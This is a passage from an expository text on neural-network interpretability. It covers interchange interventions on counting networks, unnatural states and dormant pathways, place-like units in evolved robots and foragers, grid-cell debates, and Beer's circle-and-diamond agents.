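With different symbols and a rotation, the up-down count fits far better than the item count. This is good evidence that these networks keep a running difference. They learned to do this without ever seeing a symbol for a number.

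The GRUs with a shared symbol fit neither program under a rotation. The researchers plotted the main components of one such network's activity and found that the state moved along a line as the network read the items. At the trigger, the state jumped back to the start of a parallel line and moved in the same direction again, at a speed that depended on the quantity. The researchers wrote a third program to imitate this pattern, but only 58.1 per cent of swaps agreed with it.

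The linear mapping is less constrained than a rotation because its directions need not be at right angles. It gives high scores for both programs, even in networks that the rotation could not match to either. This is partly because the up-down count is the item count minus the response count, so a linear mapping can construct it from those two. A researcher can use the mapping to control the network through either program, but the scores don't show which program the network follows, so Grant and colleagues do not conclude that the shared-symbol GRUs have a distinct count.

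In an LSTM with a hidden state of 20 numbers, the activations of two units followed the count closely enough that someone with only the recordings could easily have called them counters. Swapping both units produced the right behaviour only 39.9 per cent of the time, and the errors had no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. In the same network, swapping along one direction found by the linear mapping produced the right behaviour 82.6 per cent of the time.

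In the GRUs, swaps failed more often when the counts were large or far apart, so the counts were not quite like variables in a computer program. The researchers suggest that this may be because the networks had more training on small counts, since a network that counts to 15 also passes through every smaller number. Small counts were also more common in the pairs used to find the directions, so some of the failures may come from how the directions were found rather than from the network.

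For comparison, they trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, which can use all the earlier symbols at every step. After the first of two layers, they replaced the whole state at the latest symbol with one from another run. In 96.4 per cent of cases, this did not change the transformer's behaviour. The transformer kept no running count there, because it recalculated the answer from the earlier symbols at each step. The transformers did the task about as well as the recurrent networks, so behaviour alone would not have revealed this difference.

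### States the network never enters

A swap can combine two ordinary states into one that the network never has by itself. Grant and colleagues explain this geometrically in their later paper on altered states. Suppose the activations of two units always stay within a circle of radius 1. If the base state is (0, 1) and the source state is (1, 0), replacing the base's first activation with the source's gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues show that repeated swaps will eventually leave any single connected region of states unless the region is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

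They also measured the problem in three common kinds of intervention, including distributed alignment search on a language model. In each case, the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other. Hope's experiments may have had the same problem, because holding several units at their averages can create a combination that never occurs in an ordinary trial.

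Some unnatural states are harmless. Setting the robot's unit B to 5 would be very unusual, but B's weight to the output is zero, so the output would not change. In other networks, a later layer may respond only to the sign of an activation, so an unusual size makes no difference.

Grant and colleagues also constructed a harmful case. A layer of four units has the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. A unit in the next layer adds the first two activations, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the four natural states, the sums are 0, 0, −1 and −2, so this unit outputs zero for all of them. The network recognises class A using two other units.

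A researcher might try to turn B into A by adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The silent unit switches on and the other two stay off, so the network gives the predicted answer, A, but through a mechanism it never uses without the intervention.

The damage may also appear only in some circumstances. In an extended version of this network, a separate context signal can produce a third answer, C. With a natural state, the network answers C only if the signal is at least 1, but with the altered state a signal of 0.9 is enough. An experimenter who tested only weaker signals would miss this.

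Their remedy is to penalise unnatural states during the search for directions. In the adding network, the altered state should hold a + b = 9 and c = 3. The network has states like this on real inputs such as (4, 5, 3) and (2, 7, 3), so the researcher can average those states and penalise the altered state for its distance from the average. The search then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{behaviour}} + \varepsilon L_{\text{distance}}$$

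The first term measures how badly the outputs fit the predictions, and ε sets the strength of the penalty.

With a small ε, the penalty brought altered states in a seven-billion-parameter language model closer to the natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. In a small network with ten artificial classes, Grant and colleagues used a modified distance term without the behaviour term. The gap between altered and natural states, measured by how far one set of points has to move to match the other, fell from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99 per cent either way, but directions found with the distance term worked better when they were found using one group of classes and tested on another.

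That is a practical reason to prefer natural states, although the evidence comes from a very simple network. A silent pathway may have switched on even when the distance is small. The researchers also have no general method for telling harmful changes from harmless ones, because whether a change matters depends on the claim being tested. For example, an unusual activation that does not change the output could still undermine a claim about the intermediate layers.

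### Effects through a dormant pathway

A search over directions can have this problem even if every swap gives the predicted answer. For example, suppose that in the hand-built robot, C's weight to the output is −8 instead of −4, and the output unit has a bias of 2. C's activation is always 0.5, regardless of the light, so the two changes cancel and the robot steers exactly as before. C still affects the output, and B still follows the light but has no effect on the output.

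Now suppose a researcher swaps the difference B − C and leaves the sum B + C alone. With the light on the left, B is 0.881 and C is 0.5, so the difference is 0.381 and the sum is 1.381. With the light on the right, B is 0.119 and C is still 0.5, so the difference is −0.381. Putting this difference into the first run makes B 0.5 and C 0.881. The output unit then receives 4 × 0.881 − 8 × 0.881 + 2 = −1.52, and its activation is 0.179, the same as for a light on the right.

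The opposite swap works equally well, so the direction B − C scores 100 per cent, the same as unit A. But the unaltered robot doesn't use this direction to steer. The swap transfers B's information to C, which normally carries none, and C passes it on to the output. A search based only on the outputs would rank this direction as highly as A.

According to Grant and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that distributed alignment search can produce this kind of interaction between activity that later layers ignore and a dormant part that doesn't vary across inputs. Changing a dormant part always creates an unnatural state. In the robot, C is 0.5 when the light really is on the right, so a penalty on distance from the natural state would favour A over the direction B − C.

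Another check is to swap the parts of a direction separately. Swapping B or C alone leaves the robot's steering unchanged, which exposes the false result. However, this check can also reject a correct interpretation. In the adding network, swapping either unit alone did not give 12, although the network used exactly the direction for a + b. Both of those units vary with the input and affect the output in ordinary runs, whereas B varies without affecting the output and C affects the output without varying. A researcher therefore also needs to know what each part does without intervention.

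## Units that look like place cells

Researchers who study moving agents often plot a unit's average activation at every point on the floor. If the unit is active in only one area, they may conclude that it encodes location, by analogy with an animal's place cells, which fire mainly when the animal is in one spot. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported such cells in the hippocampus in 1971. Their firing depends on nearby and distant landmarks but not on which way the animal faces, according to *Adapting hippocampus multi-scale place field distributions in cluttered environments optimizes spatial navigation*.

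An activity map is a tuning curve with two horizontal axes, and it can mislead in the same way. Sensor readings depend on where an agent is, so a unit that responds only to the current readings can look like a place cell. Suppose a robot in a corridor has one sensor for each end wall. If its position x runs from 0 at the left end to 1 at the right, the sensors read 1 − x and x. A bell-shaped value unit with weights of 2 and −2 receives a net input of 2(1 − x) − 2x = 2 − 4x. Its activation is 1 in the middle of the corridor but only 0.04 a quarter of the way along. The map shows a place field, although the unit responds only to how closely the two readings match.

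### A robot that returns to its charger

*Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (Floreano and Mondada, 1996) describes a controller evolved on a Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 55 mm across. The robot drove around a walled 40 × 45 cm arena. A tower of small lamps in one corner provided the only light, and black paint on the floor beneath it marked the charging area. The battery was simulated; with the real one, the ten-day experiment would have taken about six years. The simulated battery lasted 50 steps, or about 20 seconds, and refilled instantly when the robot reached the black floor.

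At each step the robot scored V(1 − i), where V was its average wheel speed and i was the highest reading from its proximity sensors. It scored nothing on the black floor. The formula had no term for the charger, but a robot that recharged could run for up to 150 steps instead of 50, which gave it more time to score.

The network had 12 inputs: eight for proximity, two for light, one for the brightness of the floor and one for the battery level. These inputs fed five recurrently connected hidden units, which controlled two motors. Evolution set all 102 weights and biases. After 240 generations, the best robot repeatedly crossed the arena and returned to the charger with about a tenth of its battery left.

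Floreano and Mondada first tested what this behaviour depended on. They started the robot from four points equally far from the charger. With a full battery it avoided the charging area, and with a nearly empty one it drove straight there. When they switched off the lamps, it moved around much as before until the battery ran low, then circled in the middle of the arena for its last 18 steps. So it evidently needed the light to find the charger.

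The hidden unit v_h4 prompted the comparison with place cells. While the robot drove freely, this unit's activation stayed low, apart from brief changes after turns, until the battery ran low, and then rose until the robot reached the charger. To map the unit's activity, the researchers held the signals from the recurrent connections at their average values, placed the robot at regularly spaced points and took one reading at each. They made four maps, with the battery full or nearly empty and the robot facing towards the light or away from it. The maps varied smoothly across the arena, and the charging area was recognisable in them. They changed greatly with the robot's heading but hardly at all with the battery level, although the unit's activity during free driving had looked like a battery signal.

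Floreano and Mondada conclude that v_h4 both monitors the battery and orients the robot. They also conclude that the robot's behaviour relies on an internal representation of its environment and cannot be explained as reactions to stimuli. The maps are poor evidence for the second conclusion because they were made with the recurrent signals fixed, so the unit's activation depended only on the current sensor readings, as in the corridor example. R, the information that internal states carry beyond those readings, would be zero.

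Other observations suggest that internal states mattered. From a few starting positions, the robot missed the charger if it began at rest but could reach it if it was already moving. Cutting all the recurrent connections left the robot unable to navigate properly. But that lesion removed the feedback to all five hidden units, and the researchers don't report altering v_h4 alone. To test the battery label, they could have given v_h4 its low-battery activation while the battery was full and checked whether the robot returned to the charger early. To test the location label, they could have given v_h4 the activation it had somewhere else in the arena and checked whether the robot steered as if it were there.

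The researchers say only that v_h4 "vaguely resembles" place cells. Its activation varies across the whole arena instead of being confined to one part of it, and its dependence on heading is closer to that of head-direction cells in rats.

### Foragers that keep track of their last meal

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, did alter individual units. Their simulated foragers lived for 150 steps on a walled square grid, and their fitness was the food they ate minus the poison they ate. The poison was scattered everywhere, but the food was only in a zone in the south-western corner. Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, describes a grid of 30 × 30 squares, with 30 items of food in a 10 × 11 zone and 250 items of poison.

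An agent could sense its own square and the three squares ahead, but it could tell food from poison only when standing on the item. Its controller was a recurrent network of 15 to 50 units, each either on or off. Some agents also had a sensor that gave their grid coordinates, while others had no information about their position.

The successful agents of both types switched between exploring and grazing. When exploring, they walked in straight lines, turned at walls and ignored items on either side. When grazing, they stayed in a small area and turned to examine items on either side. They mostly explored outside the food zone and grazed inside it.

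In both types, the researchers found a hidden unit that was usually on outside the food zone and off inside it. From the maps alone, one could say that this unit encoded location in both. Moving the food and controlling the unit revealed what the maps could not:

| Test | Agents with a position sensor | Agents without one |
|---|---|---|
| Food in the usual corner | Unit mostly off in that corner | Unit mostly off in that corner |
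| Food moved to the north wall | Unit still off in the old corner, and the agent's score falls almost to zero | Unit mostly off around the new food, and the agent copes |
| Food in two zones | Agent grazes only in the old corner | Agent grazes in both zones |
| Unit held on | Agent explores everywhere | Agent explores everywhere |
| Unit held off | Agent grazes everywhere | Agent grazes everywhere |

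In the agents without a position sensor, the unit's activity varied with how recently the agent had eaten. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues plotted the unit's average activity against the number of steps since the agent's last meal, and found that it dropped sharply after a meal and then gradually recovered.

Eating switched the unit off by strongly inhibiting it. The unit switched on again when its input from other units exceeded a threshold about one standard deviation above that input's average. If the input followed a normal distribution, it would exceed that threshold on about 16 per cent of steps. Once the unit was on, a strong connection to itself kept it on until the next meal. The network itself was deterministic, so the variation in the input came from the scattered items and from the smell sensor, which gave random readings on empty squares.

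To check this account, the researchers replaced the unit with a simple random process and left the rest of the network running. The replacement switched off after every meal. At each later step, it switched on with probability p if the agent sensed a wall and q if it didn't. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the agent's fitness was 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. The replacement's only information about location was whether the agent sensed a wall, so the unit could make most of its contribution to the agent's performance without any other location information.

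The same process explains the map. Food keeps switching the unit off while the agent is in the food zone. If the agent then walks away and meets no walls, the chance that the replacement is still off after n steps without food is 0.9ⁿ, or 59 per cent after five steps, 35 per cent after ten and 12 per cent after twenty. Average activity therefore rises with distance from the food, even though nothing in the network measures distance.

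"Time since the last meal" is a better label for the unit than "location", but it fits less well without poison in the environment. When the researchers removed all the poison, the unit's activity no longer rose steadily after a meal, and the agents' performance fell by 10 per cent. The mechanism had evolved in an environment with 250 items of poison and used the variation they caused.

#### From place cell to command neuron

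The title of the first version, *Spontaneous Evolution of Command Neurons, Place Cells and Memory Mechanisms* (1999), included place cells. Of these terms, the journal version's title has only "command neurons", which neurobiologists use for single nerve cells whose activity controls a whole pattern of behaviour. Such cells exist in crayfish, sea slugs and other animals, and feeding-related arousal affects some of them.

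Holding the unit on or off reliably selected the agent's mode wherever the agent was, which supports the new label. In one agent without a position sensor, the researchers held each hidden unit in turn at its average activity, and only the command neuron made a significant difference to fitness. When the command neuron was on, it changed the total input to the output units, so the same sensor readings led to exploring instead of grazing.

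The role of the other hidden units is less certain. In a draft from October 1999, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues wrote that the joint activity of these units drove the memory. The journal version reports that holding all of them at their average values caused no significant loss, so they only supplied a constant input. However, it plots results only for units held one at a time, which cannot rule out that some units duplicate each other's work. The draft also mentions agents that evolved with food in the middle of the arena. These agents also switched between modes, but no single unit was responsible for the switching, so a command neuron is only one way to solve this kind of task.

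In agents with a position sensor, the command neuron also seemed sensitive to heading. The area where it was off extended further north when the agent faced north and further east when it faced east. The researchers point out that this helps an agent turn back after accidentally leaving the food zone. But a unit that responded a step or two late would produce the same maps, because an agent facing north just outside the zone has often left it a moment earlier, and the unit would not yet have switched on. Placing the agent there directly, instead of letting it walk out of the zone, would help distinguish a delay from a response to heading.

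### Place-like units in networks with random weights

*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* (Luo, Mok and Love, 2024) looked for spatial cell types in networks that had never had to navigate, unlike the foragers, which had to find their way to food. These were image-recognition networks with millions of weights, far more than the controllers above. The researchers tested each network after it had learned to recognise objects and again with random weights.

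The researchers built a virtual room and took pictures from 289 points on its floor, facing 24 directions at each. They fed the pictures to the networks and classified the units using criteria from neuroscience. A place unit had to have at least one active patch covering no more than half the floor. A border unit had to be sufficiently more active near one wall than in the middle, and a head-direction unit had to prefer some headings to others. Both the trained and untrained networks contained units of all three types. Many units met more than one criterion, most often those for place and direction.

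Nearby viewpoints give similar pictures, so even a network with random connections will often produce similar activations at neighbouring points. Luo and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict position, heading and distance to the nearest wall. The probes did better than chance on new viewpoints, even when the network was untrained.

They then ranked the units by how closely they matched each spatial type, excluded the highest-ranked ones and trained new probes on the rest. This made little difference to the probes' errors, even when they excluded a large proportion of the units. Excluding the same number at random had a similar effect, while excluding the units with the largest weights in the original probes increased the errors more. Spatial information was therefore spread across many units, and those with recognisable spatial types were not especially useful to the probes.

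Luo and colleagues go too far in concluding that such cell types are superfluous to spatial cognition. They excluded units from their probes but did not ablate them in a network performing a spatial task, so they could not test whether losing those units would impair performance. Each new probe could also adjust to whichever units remained. In comments published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, one reviewer said the researchers would need to have a network navigate and then lesion its spatially tuned units.

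The reviewers also questioned the resemblance to real cells. Few of the place units were independent of heading, whereas many place cells are. The networks relied entirely on vision, but spatial cells in rodents keep working in the dark. The study also reported no grid cells, another type of spatial cell. Luo and colleagues replied that they meant the networks as a null model, a baseline showing what one can find without any system for navigation, and not as a model of the brain.

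The result is a convincing baseline, and researchers can make the same comparison with a small robot. They would give its controller random weights, lead it around the same arena and check whether place-like units still appear.

### The dispute over grid-like units

A grid cell fires at many places, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Researchers have often linked these cells to path integration, which means keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements:

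$$x_T = x_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\,\Delta t$$

Here x₀ is the starting position, vₜ is the velocity at step t and Δt is the length of a step. *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* cites several studies in which recurrent networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units. These results seem to suggest that grid cells are a natural solution to path integration.

In 2022, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the grid-like units owed more to how researchers had set up the training. In many of these experiments, the network receives velocities and must output the activity of simulated place cells that the researchers design. Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks could learn path integration without developing grid-like units. Whether the units appeared depended on choices such as giving each simulated place cell a single field, making all the fields nearly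 the same size and using a difference-of-Gaussians tuning curve.

This curve is a narrow bump minus a wider one, so activity is highest at the centre of the field and dips below zero around it. It matters because it favours patterns of one size. Suppose the bumps have widths σ₁ and σ₂ and the same total volume. The strength of a wave-like pattern with spatial frequency k in the curve is then proportional to

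$$e^{-\sigma_1^2k^2/2} - e^{-\sigma_2^2k^2/2}$$

This strength is zero for infinitely long waves, where k = 0, and almost zero for very short ones. If σ₂² = 2σ₁², it is greatest at a wavelength of about 5.3σ₁, or 53 cm when σ₁ is 10 cm. A single bump is strongest at k = 0, so it doesn't favour any finite wavelength, and a mixture of widths favours many wavelengths at once. The researchers' choice of target curve therefore partly determines the spacing of any lattice that appears.

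Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory of how grid-like units arise in these networks correctly predicts when the units will and won't appear. Schaeffer and colleagues responded in 2023 that recordings from real place cells probably do not meet the theory's assumptions. Both groups agree that the targets affect whether grid-like units appear in the networks. They disagree mainly about whether such networks explain why brains have grid cells.

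Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), in *NeuroAI*, asked whether grid cells are for path integration, and the question remains open. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, interpret grid cells as precise codes for path integration within biological constraints. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, trained a recurrent network on path integration and obtained units that resemble place cells, without relying on grid cells.

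Path integration does not require grid-like units, but a network that has them may still use them. Researchers at Stanford tested this in 2021 with simulated experiments on a network whose units resembled real grid cells and other cells from the same brain region. They found that units without an easily named pattern were probably just as involved in path integration as the grid and border units.

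### From an activity map to a representation of place

An activity map mixes the effect of location on a unit's activity with the effects of everything that usually varies with location. For the foragers, this included the time since the last meal, and for the image-recognition networks, it was the view from each point. The map can still predict where a unit will be active, as long as the agent behaves the same way in the same surroundings.

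If the unit represents place and the agent uses this representation, two further predictions follow. The unit's activity should still follow location when the food, the view or the agent's recent history changes, and altering that activity should make the agent behave as if it were somewhere else. The command neuron in foragers without a position sensor fails the first test, because its map moved with the food. No one has run the second test on the Khepera's v_h4, and it cannot be run on Luo and colleagues' networks, because those networks produce no spatial behaviour.

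The command neuron in foragers with a position sensor does well on both tests. When the food moved, the neuron's map stayed in the old corner and the agent grazed in the wrong place, as expected if the neuron wrongly indicated a food zone there. Holding the neuron off made the agent graze wherever it was. Because the neuron is either on or off, this has the same immediate effect as an interchange intervention that copies its state from inside the corner.

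Even here, "encodes being in or near the south-western corner" fits the recordings and interventions better than "encodes location", which is too strong. Identifying one of the 900 squares on the grid takes log₂ 900, or about 9.8 bits, and a single on-off unit can carry at most 1 bit at a time.

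## Evolved agents and robots that tell shapes apart

Researchers have evolved small networks that make a real robot or simulated agents approach one shape and avoid another. These networks seem a good place to look for representations, because we already have ordinary words for the shapes they must distinguish. In the best-studied cases, the networks used a cue much simpler than the shape, and people still disagree about whether they represent anything.

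### A robot that approaches a triangle

*Seeing the Light* (Harvey, Husbands and Cliff, 1994) describes a robot whose controllers evolved in the real world. The robot was a cylinder 15 cm across, hanging from a frame that moved it around an arena with dark walls. Its network received only three numbers from the camera image, each the average brightness of a circular patch on a scale from 0 to 15. Evolution set the size and position of the patches as well as the wiring of the network.

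The task became harder in stages. The first populations had to approach a wall covered in white paper, and later ones had to approach a small white target. The researchers then put up a white triangle and a white rectangle with the same height and base width. Husbands and colleagues explain that a controller gained points when the robot got closer to the triangle and lost points when it came near the rectangle. After about 15 more generations, the best controllers took the robot to the triangle from all four starting positions. The fittest one also succeeded when the researchers changed the targets' positions relative to each other.

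This controller used only two of the three patches. The robot turned when their brightness was the same and drove straight ahead when it differed. This rule could separate the targets as follows. Suppose one patch is directly above the other, and that white paper reads 15 and the dark wall 0. As the robot turns, the image sweeps across both patches. The vertical side of the rectangle reaches them at the same moment, so both readings jump from 0 to 15 and the robot keeps turning. The sloping side of the triangle reaches the lower patch first, so that patch reads 15 while the upper one still reads 0, and the robot drives forwards. If it drifts off the edge, the readings become equal and it turns until they differ again. The real robot likewise fixed on the triangle's sloping edge and moved towards it.

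"Triangle detector" would be a poor name for this mechanism, because in the example a slanted strip of white paper would also attract the robot, as would a rectangle low enough for the upper patch to pass above it. The network depends on the robot's turning to sweep the edge across the patches, and does not combine three sides or count corners. The controllers were also sensitive to lighting, as one would expect given that they relied on brightness. Before the researchers screened the arena from daylight, controllers that worked well by day did badly under artificial light at night, and vice versa.

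### Beer's agent and the width of the object

Beer evolved simulated agents with seven rays and five hidden units to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. The best agent scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials used during evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. It first centred any object in its field of view, then swung from side to side beneath it. The swings shrank until the agent was directly underneath if the object was a circle, but if it was a diamond, the agent paused at the second reversal and then moved away.

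The circles were 30 units across. The diamonds had sides of 30 units, so they were 30√2, or about 42.4, units wide. A circle fits exactly inside such a diamond, so the two objects differ only at the diamond's four corners, three of which the agent can detect. Beer tried all eight combinations of these three corners. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent avoid the object, while the corner pointing down at the agent made very little difference. He then varied the width of diamonds, ellipses, wedges and horizontal lines. On average, the agent switched from catching to avoiding at a width of 33.1 units.

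Catching increased again at widths of about 40, which a simple threshold does not explain. To explain it, Beer calculated what the agent would do if an object stayed at one point in its field of view. With constant sensor readings, the network settles to a steady output, which gives the agent's eventual sideways speed. Repeating the calculation for every point produces a map of the regions where the agent moves towards the object and those where it moves away. In a central region it stays still, because signals from the middle five rays, or from all seven, inhibit the hidden units more than they excite them.

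In a real trial the object moves through this map too quickly for the network to settle, a lag Beer calls "neuronal inertia". This lag carries the agent past the object, causing the swings. When Beer reduced it by shortening the hidden units' time constants, the agent became much worse at telling the objects apart. The agent catches an object if it loses its inertia while the object is in the still region, and avoids the object if an avoidance region drives the agent away first.

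Width matters because a wider object blocks the outer rays while it is still higher up. For a diamond of width w, the top of the still region is at a height of

$$y = \frac{m\,w}{2}$$

where m is the slope of the outermost of the middle five rays. If the seven rays fan out evenly over 30 degrees, that ray is 10 degrees from the vertical and m is about 5.67. The still region then starts at a height of 85 for a diamond 30 units wide and at 120 for a standard one.

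The agent crosses beneath the object several times during the fall. With a circle, the still region traps the agent at the fourth crossing. As objects get wider, the region moves up, and at widths of about 40 it traps the agent at the third crossing. Beer reasoned that with even wider diamonds, the region should trap the agent at the second crossing and then at the first. When he tested them, catching rose again between widths of about 47.7 and 54.5, and once more from about 59.

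This strongly supports his account, since he had predicted behaviour towards objects unlike any the agent had evolved with. It also rules out an obvious alternative, that the network measures width and avoids anything above a limit. Such an agent would not start catching diamonds again as they got wider.

Beer also tested his account inside the network. Hidden unit 9 drives the swings in one direction, and unit 12 inhibits unit 9 during the last swing before a catch. Beer predicted that cutting the connection between them just as a circle entered the still region would make the agent overshoot. It did, and the agent then avoided the circle. The timing of the cut left the earlier swings unaffected, which makes this test more informative than an ordinary ablation. By contrast, when he removed hidden unit 10 altogether, performance with circles fell only from 95.08 to 88.77 per cent, and performance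 with diamonds hardly changed.

### Why Beer doubts that the agent has representations

Beer found no unit that detected circles or corners, and no evidence that any combination of hidden units represented width. The same units were active at several points in both circle and diamond trials. He also found no single moment at which the agent decided. When he replaced a falling circle with a diamond, or the reverse, the agent's final response depended on exactly when he made the switch. Delaying the switch slightly could reverse the response, and delaying it further could reverse it back. He suggests that the agent in effect makes and unmakes its decision until the action is nearly complete.

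Beer rejects the argument that an agent must have representations if it responds differently to the same sensor readings on different occasions. He says this requires only internal state, which every physical system has. He compares a mistaken catch to a juggler's mistimed throw, an error of coordination that does not require a false message inside the agent. If disturbing a unit causes such an error, he says, the unit has a role in the dynamics, but this doesn't show that it represents anything.

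Beer is right that lesions of this kind cannot show that a representation exists, but they cannot rule one out either. His analysis traced how activity produced movement, but it did not include a probe for width or a swap of hidden states between circle and diamond trials. His evidence against single-unit detectors is therefore good, but his evidence against a pattern spread over all five hidden units is much weaker.

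### Two sensors and a gap

When Beer first described the task in 1996, he wondered whether agents distinguished smooth objects from pointed ones. Fitzpatrick wrote a course paper in response, and found that agents didn't need to because they could use width. His agent avoided a circle when he enlarged it to 42.4 units, and caught a diamond when he shrank it to a width of 30. All the agents he evolved for Beer's version of the task relied on width in some way. He suspected that Beer's agent did too, and Beer's 2003 analysis supports this.

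Fitzpatrick's agent caught objects with widths of roughly 20 to 30 and avoided both wider and narrower ones, so it did not simply catch everything below a certain width either.

Fitzpatrick found a more specific cue by feeding one sensor at a time the opposite shape's readings. When the object started on the agent's right, the two sensors that mattered were the rightmost one and the one just left of centre. Their active periods were separated by a gap for a circle but overlapped for a diamond. By artificially changing the length of the gap, Fitzpatrick could produce anything from full attraction to full avoidance. When he reduced every sensor to an on-off signal, the agent still chose correctly but was slightly less efficient at catching.

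The gap predicted width well in these trials, though it also depended on how far away the object was when the agent passed beneath it. "Responds to width" is therefore more accurate than "responds to circles", and "responds to the gap between two sensors" is more accurate still. Recordings of the hidden units could not have shown this, because every unit's activity correlated with width.

To find out when his agent made its choice, Fitzpatrick switched the object's shape during the fall. His agent, unlike Beer's, responded to the new shape only if it appeared early enough. Small perturbations to single hidden units changed the outcome only when he applied them to unit 2 or 5, between about steps 50 and 100. When the object started on the left, the sensitive units were their mirror images, 4 and 1.

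### A bifurcation or a representation

Fitzpatrick recognised that the state of units 2 and 5 during this period resembled a representation in that it correlated with the object and strongly affected what the agent did next. He still preferred to "call a bifurcation a bifurcation", meaning a point at which a small difference sends the system towards one of two outcomes. He preferred this because the same activations mean something different earlier and later, the sensitive period shifts with the distance to the object, and different units are involved when the object is on the other side. He also could not identify a part of the agent that used the supposed representation.

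The change of units is weak evidence because Fitzpatrick, following Beer, had forced the network to be symmetrical. Whatever units 2 and 5 do for an object on the right, units 4 and 1 must do for one on the left. A short-lived meaning doesn't rule out representation either. A location in a computer's memory can hold a price at one moment and a date at the next, and the program works because it reads the location at the right time. But anyone who claims that units 2 and 5 represent something needs to specify when they do.

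A bifurcation can also depend on a state that carries information. Suppose a single internal variable x follows the rule

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x - x^3$$

Any positive starting value of x rises or falls to 1, and any negative one goes to −1. Suppose too that the agent approaches the object if x ends at 1 and flees if it ends at −1. A circle sets x to 0.01 and a diamond sets it to −0.01. If an experimenter subtracts 0.02 right after a circle sets x, the agent flees. If the experimenter instead waits five units of time, x has grown to 0.83 and subtracting 0.02 has no lasting effect. The variable therefore has a brief sensitive period, much like the one Fitzpatrick found, even though it carries information about the shape from the start.

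If a coin toss set x to 0.01 or −0.01 instead, kicks would have exactly the same effects, but x would carry no information about the object. Kicks can therefore show where and when a network is sensitive, but not whether the sensitive state carries information.

Fitzpatrick's agent usually chose correctly, so its choices were not random. But the information it used could have been in the other hidden units, or in its position relative to the object. To test this, one could copy the activations of units 2 and 5 from a circle trial into a diamond trial during the sensitive period, with the agent in the same position in both. If these two units carry the information that the agent uses, it should catch the diamond. As a control, one could copy the activations from another diamond trial with a slightly different starting position, which should not change the response. This control is essential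 because almost any disturbance during the sensitive period might reverse the choice. If the agent caught the diamond only when all five hidden units were copied, the information would be spread across the network.

Fitzpatrick looked for a distributed representation using several methods that reduce the five activations to fewer dimensions, and found none. Such methods can miss information that accounts for little of the activity. He mentions in a footnote that another agent he evolved had a unit that was high for diamonds and low for circles, so the task doesn't prevent a convenient shape unit from evolving, even though this agent lacked one. His conclusion that an agent can do this task without a representation in the conventional sense may be correct, but these experiments don't establish it.

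### Doing the task without internal state

The object in Beer's task stays in view until the agent moves away from it, so the agent has less need for memory. *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents* (Mirolli, 2012) followed Beer in evolving simple agents and examining their internal states, but explicitly defined a representation as a state that stands in for something. Mirolli found no such states in his first experiment, a simple categorization task, but agents with no internal state at all could also perform well.

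The geometry of Beer's task suggests how this is possible. Suppose an agent has centred an object at a height of 100, and its seven rays fan out evenly from a single point. A circle then blocks three rays and a diamond blocks five. An agent without memory could follow these rules:

1. If the object is higher than this, move towards it.
2. If it is at about this height and blocks five rays, move right.
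3. If it is lower, move away from an object on one side and stay beneath an object in the centre.

Each rule uses only the current readings, which include the distance to the object. Once the agent has moved to the right of a diamond, the diamond's position in its field of view keeps the agent moving away. The agent's position therefore replaces an internal record of the shape.

Failing to find a representation in a task like this is weak evidence about whether agents need representations for harder tasks. A memoryless agent could succeed at this task, but the performance of Beer's agent fell sharply when he shortened its time constants, so it did depend on its recent past.

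Mirolli then made a simple change that made the task more "representationally hungry", and the internal states of the evolved agents did meet his criterion. Philosophers use this phrase for tasks that are hard to do without representations, for example because the agent must take account of something it can't currently sense. Beer had accepted that there was some truth in the complaint that his task was not hungry enough, and was extending his approach to tasks involving short-term memory and selective attention. Mirolli's positive result doesn't contradict Beer's negative one, because it concerns a different task, but it does show that Beer's approach of evolving agents and analysing their dynamics is compatible with finding representations.

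An agent could sometimes respond correctly to a hidden object without remembering it internally. If the object in Beer's task vanished halfway down, the agent might by then have moved slightly left for circles and slightly right for diamonds, and could respond to its own position or movement. To rule this out, an experimenter could return the agent to the centre, at rest, when the object disappears. An agent that still responded correctly would have to be using its internal state.

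### Replies to Beer

Beer's paper drew several replies in the same journal. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, welcomed it as a concrete example of the understanding that dynamical explanations can offer. Bullock (2003), in *Making Room for Representation*, asked whether Beer's method could have found a representation if there had been one. If a dynamical analysis described even a conventional symbol-processing program without mentioning representations, it would be no surprise that it described Beer's agent without them too. Bullock also pointed out that an agent's internal states might correspond to things that matter to its own mechanism but are missing from a researcher's description of the task. Fitzpatrick's gap between two sensors is an example, since nobody describing the task in advance would have listed it.

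Beer's method can at least detect memory. His maps include positions where the network has more than one settled state, so the agent's eventual speed depends on what happened earlier. In the central region, this is mainly because hidden units 8 and 12 inhibit each other. A network that permanently stored the object's shape would show up in the same way. However, the maps do not show what a stored state represents. A fair test would be to build an agent that stores the shape in a known set of units, then ask someone who hasn't seen the design to analyse it as Beer did. If that person failed to find the stored shape, the negative result for Beer's agent would be much weaker evidence.

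De Pinedo and Noble, in *Mind/body problems?*, agreed with Beer that the agent contained no circle or diamond detectors and nothing like a representation of either shape. But they objected that, in rejecting representations, he seemed to leave no place for knowledge and meaning. They argued that these belong to the agent and its environment together, not to something inside the agent. They also noted that Beer had to describe the agent as catching circles and avoiding diamonds. From the equations alone, it would be extremely hard to see what the agent's activity achieved.

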